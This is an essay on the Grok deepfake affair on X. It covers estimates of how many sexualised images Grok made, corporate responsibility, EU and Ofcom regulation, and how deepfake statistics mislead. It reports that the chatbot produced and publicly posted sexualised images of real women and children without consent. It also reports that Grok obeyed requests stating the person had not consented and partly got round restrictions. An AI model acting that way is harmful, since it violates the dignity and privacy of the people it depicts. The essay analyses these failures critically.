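In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot with its own public account there, to undress the women and children in other people's photographs or pose them sexually. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and also owned X. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

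Grok posted the results publicly, where the women and their friends could see them. On 5 January one woman demanded that a sexualised image of her be deleted, saying she had never given permission.

By 3 January a post on Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, 2026). Because the chatbot writes its own posts, readers could not tell whether anyone at the company had approved this one. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ) X limited image-making to paying users, though others could still edit pictures (The Star, *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, 2026). About a week later X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger et al. found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still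 produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

The New York Times, where Conger and her colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

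| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Images of women that an AI model classed as sexual, with some checked by hand | Men, women or children in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual |
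| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

A third estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, put the share at 85%, according to TechSpot. The researchers counted different things, which explains at least part of the difference, and the Center's definition would include an ordinary beach photograph. Neither team's method involved checking whether the people shown were real or had agreed, so the totals include an unknown number of invented people, and of users who, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves. But they leave out anything people made privately in the app.

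The Center's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an extrapolation from 101 images in its sample. With so few cases, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. This range assumes the Center judged every child's age correctly. Even 19,000 such images in eleven days would be appalling.

### Who made the pictures?

X put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That is fair to the users, who chose the victims and wanted the pictures. But it treats the company as only a host for the pictures, when it also supplied the tool that made them.

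A Grok user supplied a photograph and a sentence, and the company's system made the fake. A pen manufacturer, by contrast, never finds out what its customers write, and someone who bought darkroom equipment still had to do the forging. The closest older parallel to Grok may be an engraver who cuts a plate for counterfeit banknotes to order. He can't excuse himself by saying the customer thought of it. Grok is software and can't take the blame as the engraver can, so what matters is the company's earlier decision about which requests its system would refuse.

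Bukingolts distinguishes the operator, who uses a system to imitate somebody, from the system's creator and from the intermediary that runs the platform where people share the results. He notes that one company can be both creator and intermediary, as xAI was. The company could therefore refuse a request and also keep the picture off X.

There is evidence that it took little care over either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X must assess its service's risks for the EU every year, and she found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images when users said outright in their requests that the person had not consented,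 according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The company still did not choose any of the victims, so its wrong probably differs from its users'. Story and Jenkins might liken a private deepfake to a loaded gun left in a drawer. The company's wrong is similar, except that the drawer was open to everyone on X. This also gives a better answer to the puzzle about Pettit. A woman whom nobody has faked cannot sensibly accuse millions of strangers of dominating her, but she can accuse a company of exposing her to a risk it could easily have reduced. The same complaint would have applied to the retoucher who agreed to every request, though he could have served only a few customers a week.

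Toolmakers cannot prevent every misuse, and AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that those who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or break the safeguards. It was mainly concerned with open-source developers, who can no longer refuse requests once they have released a model for people to run on their own computers. That is a good reason not to blame the developer for each picture, but a weaker excuse if the developer could foresee at release what people would make and did nothing about it.

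The EU adopted a similar test in July 2026. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law prohibits companies from supplying AI systems intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits supplying a system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Blocking prompts and filtering output both count as precautions. What is reasonable depends partly on how the company releases the system, so open-source developers need not do everything that a website owner can. Euronews (2026) reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

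The preamble limits the ban on intimate images of adults to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so it seems to permit many of the bikini pictures that started the Grok affair. On de Ruiter's account, and perhaps on Kirkpatrick's, a woman whom strangers have put in a bikini against her will can object as well. Lawmakers may have good reasons for this limit, since a wider ban could catch clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, but the ban does little for the women in those pictures.

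The EU's ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps took effect on 2 December 2026. That day the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

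Regulators have not yet decided whether X broke the older laws. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. In Bukingolts's terms, Ofcom could investigate X as the intermediary but not xAI as the creator, although one company was both.

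Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, which X then corrected. In October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, and Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the rules it had. A Dutch court acted sooner, ruling in March that the app must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

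### Counting deepfakes

Nobody has a reliable total for deepfakes of every kind. Writers, including Rini and Cohen, often cite Deeptrace's 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic. That estimate dates from when making deepfakes was still mostly a hobby, so it should not be quoted as a current figure. Yet in May 2026, Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?* still cited a similar estimate, from the company Security Hero, that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

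Percentages like these depend on where the researchers look and what they count. Searching pornographic websites raises the share of pornography in the results and misses pictures that people share in private chats, such as the Korean Telegram room. Both companies' figures are usually quoted for videos, whereas the Grok affair mainly involved still images.

The percentage of deepfakes that are sexual can also mislead about the amount of abuse. Suppose there are 100,000 deepfakes and 96,000 are sexual. If the number of sexual deepfakes then grows tenfold to 960,000, while advertisements, jokes and dubbed films bring the total to ten million, the sexual share falls to 9.6%. Someone who looked only at the percentage would think abuse had fallen sharply.

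The number of files is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 such videos at its peak in 2023. They showed 3,800 people, an average of about eleven videos each. Nobody has worked out how many women appear in Grok's 1.8 million images. Conger and her colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among them, but also people who seemed to be ordinary users. This fits the argument that ordinary people become targets when fakes are easy to make, though it does not show what proportion of the targets they are.

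The ten-country survey of intimate fakes is a better guide to how many people are affected because it counts people instead of files. The 2.2% of respondents who reported fakes of themselves were roughly 350 people, most of whom were presumably not famous.

### Is the inequality a wrong of its own?

Older counts found that nearly all the people in pornographic deepfakes were women. The Grok estimates cannot be used to update that proportion, because the Times counted only women and the Center's overall figure combines women, men and children. But few people doubt that women are still the main targets. Targeting mainly women could be a further wrong, or it could just mean that women suffer most from the wrongs already described.

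Burglars may break into more homes in poor districts because the locks are worse there. Each household has the same complaint against its burglar as a rich household would, and the higher rate of burglary does not add to that complaint. If sexual deepfakes were like this, the imbalance between female and male victims would reflect how many women had been wronged, but would not itself wrong anyone.

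But makers of sexual deepfakes often choose a particular woman, and some want to put her in her place, whereas burglars do not usually pick a house in order to humiliate the people who live there. During the Grok affair, users began making images of women in swastika bikinis, and one target was a Jewish Holocaust survivor, according to Futurism. Such a picture would be offensive whoever was in it, but it insults her in a way it could not insult most other people. When a maker uses someone's sex, religion or history against her, she has an additional complaint against him, and she would have it even if she were the only person he had ever faked.

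Öhman goes further and locates the wrong in the practice as a whole, which he thinks helps to oppress women. The proportion of targets who are women matters more on his view, because a practice that used men and women equally would not have that effect. But we can't tell from a total why any particular maker chose his target. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a girl in his class wrongs her whether he does it out of contempt for women or to impress his friends.

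The inequality bears more directly on the responsibility of companies and governments. If a city knows that nearly all its burglaries happen in one district and sends its police elsewhere, the residents can complain about the city as well as the burglars, because the city has treated their safety as less important. When the European Commission announced its investigation of X, it said it would determine whether the company had treated the rights of Europeans, including women and children, as "collateral damage", according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. If a company knows that nearly all the victims of a feature will be women and keeps it running because it attracts users, the women have a complaint about unequal treatment that does not depend on any single picture.
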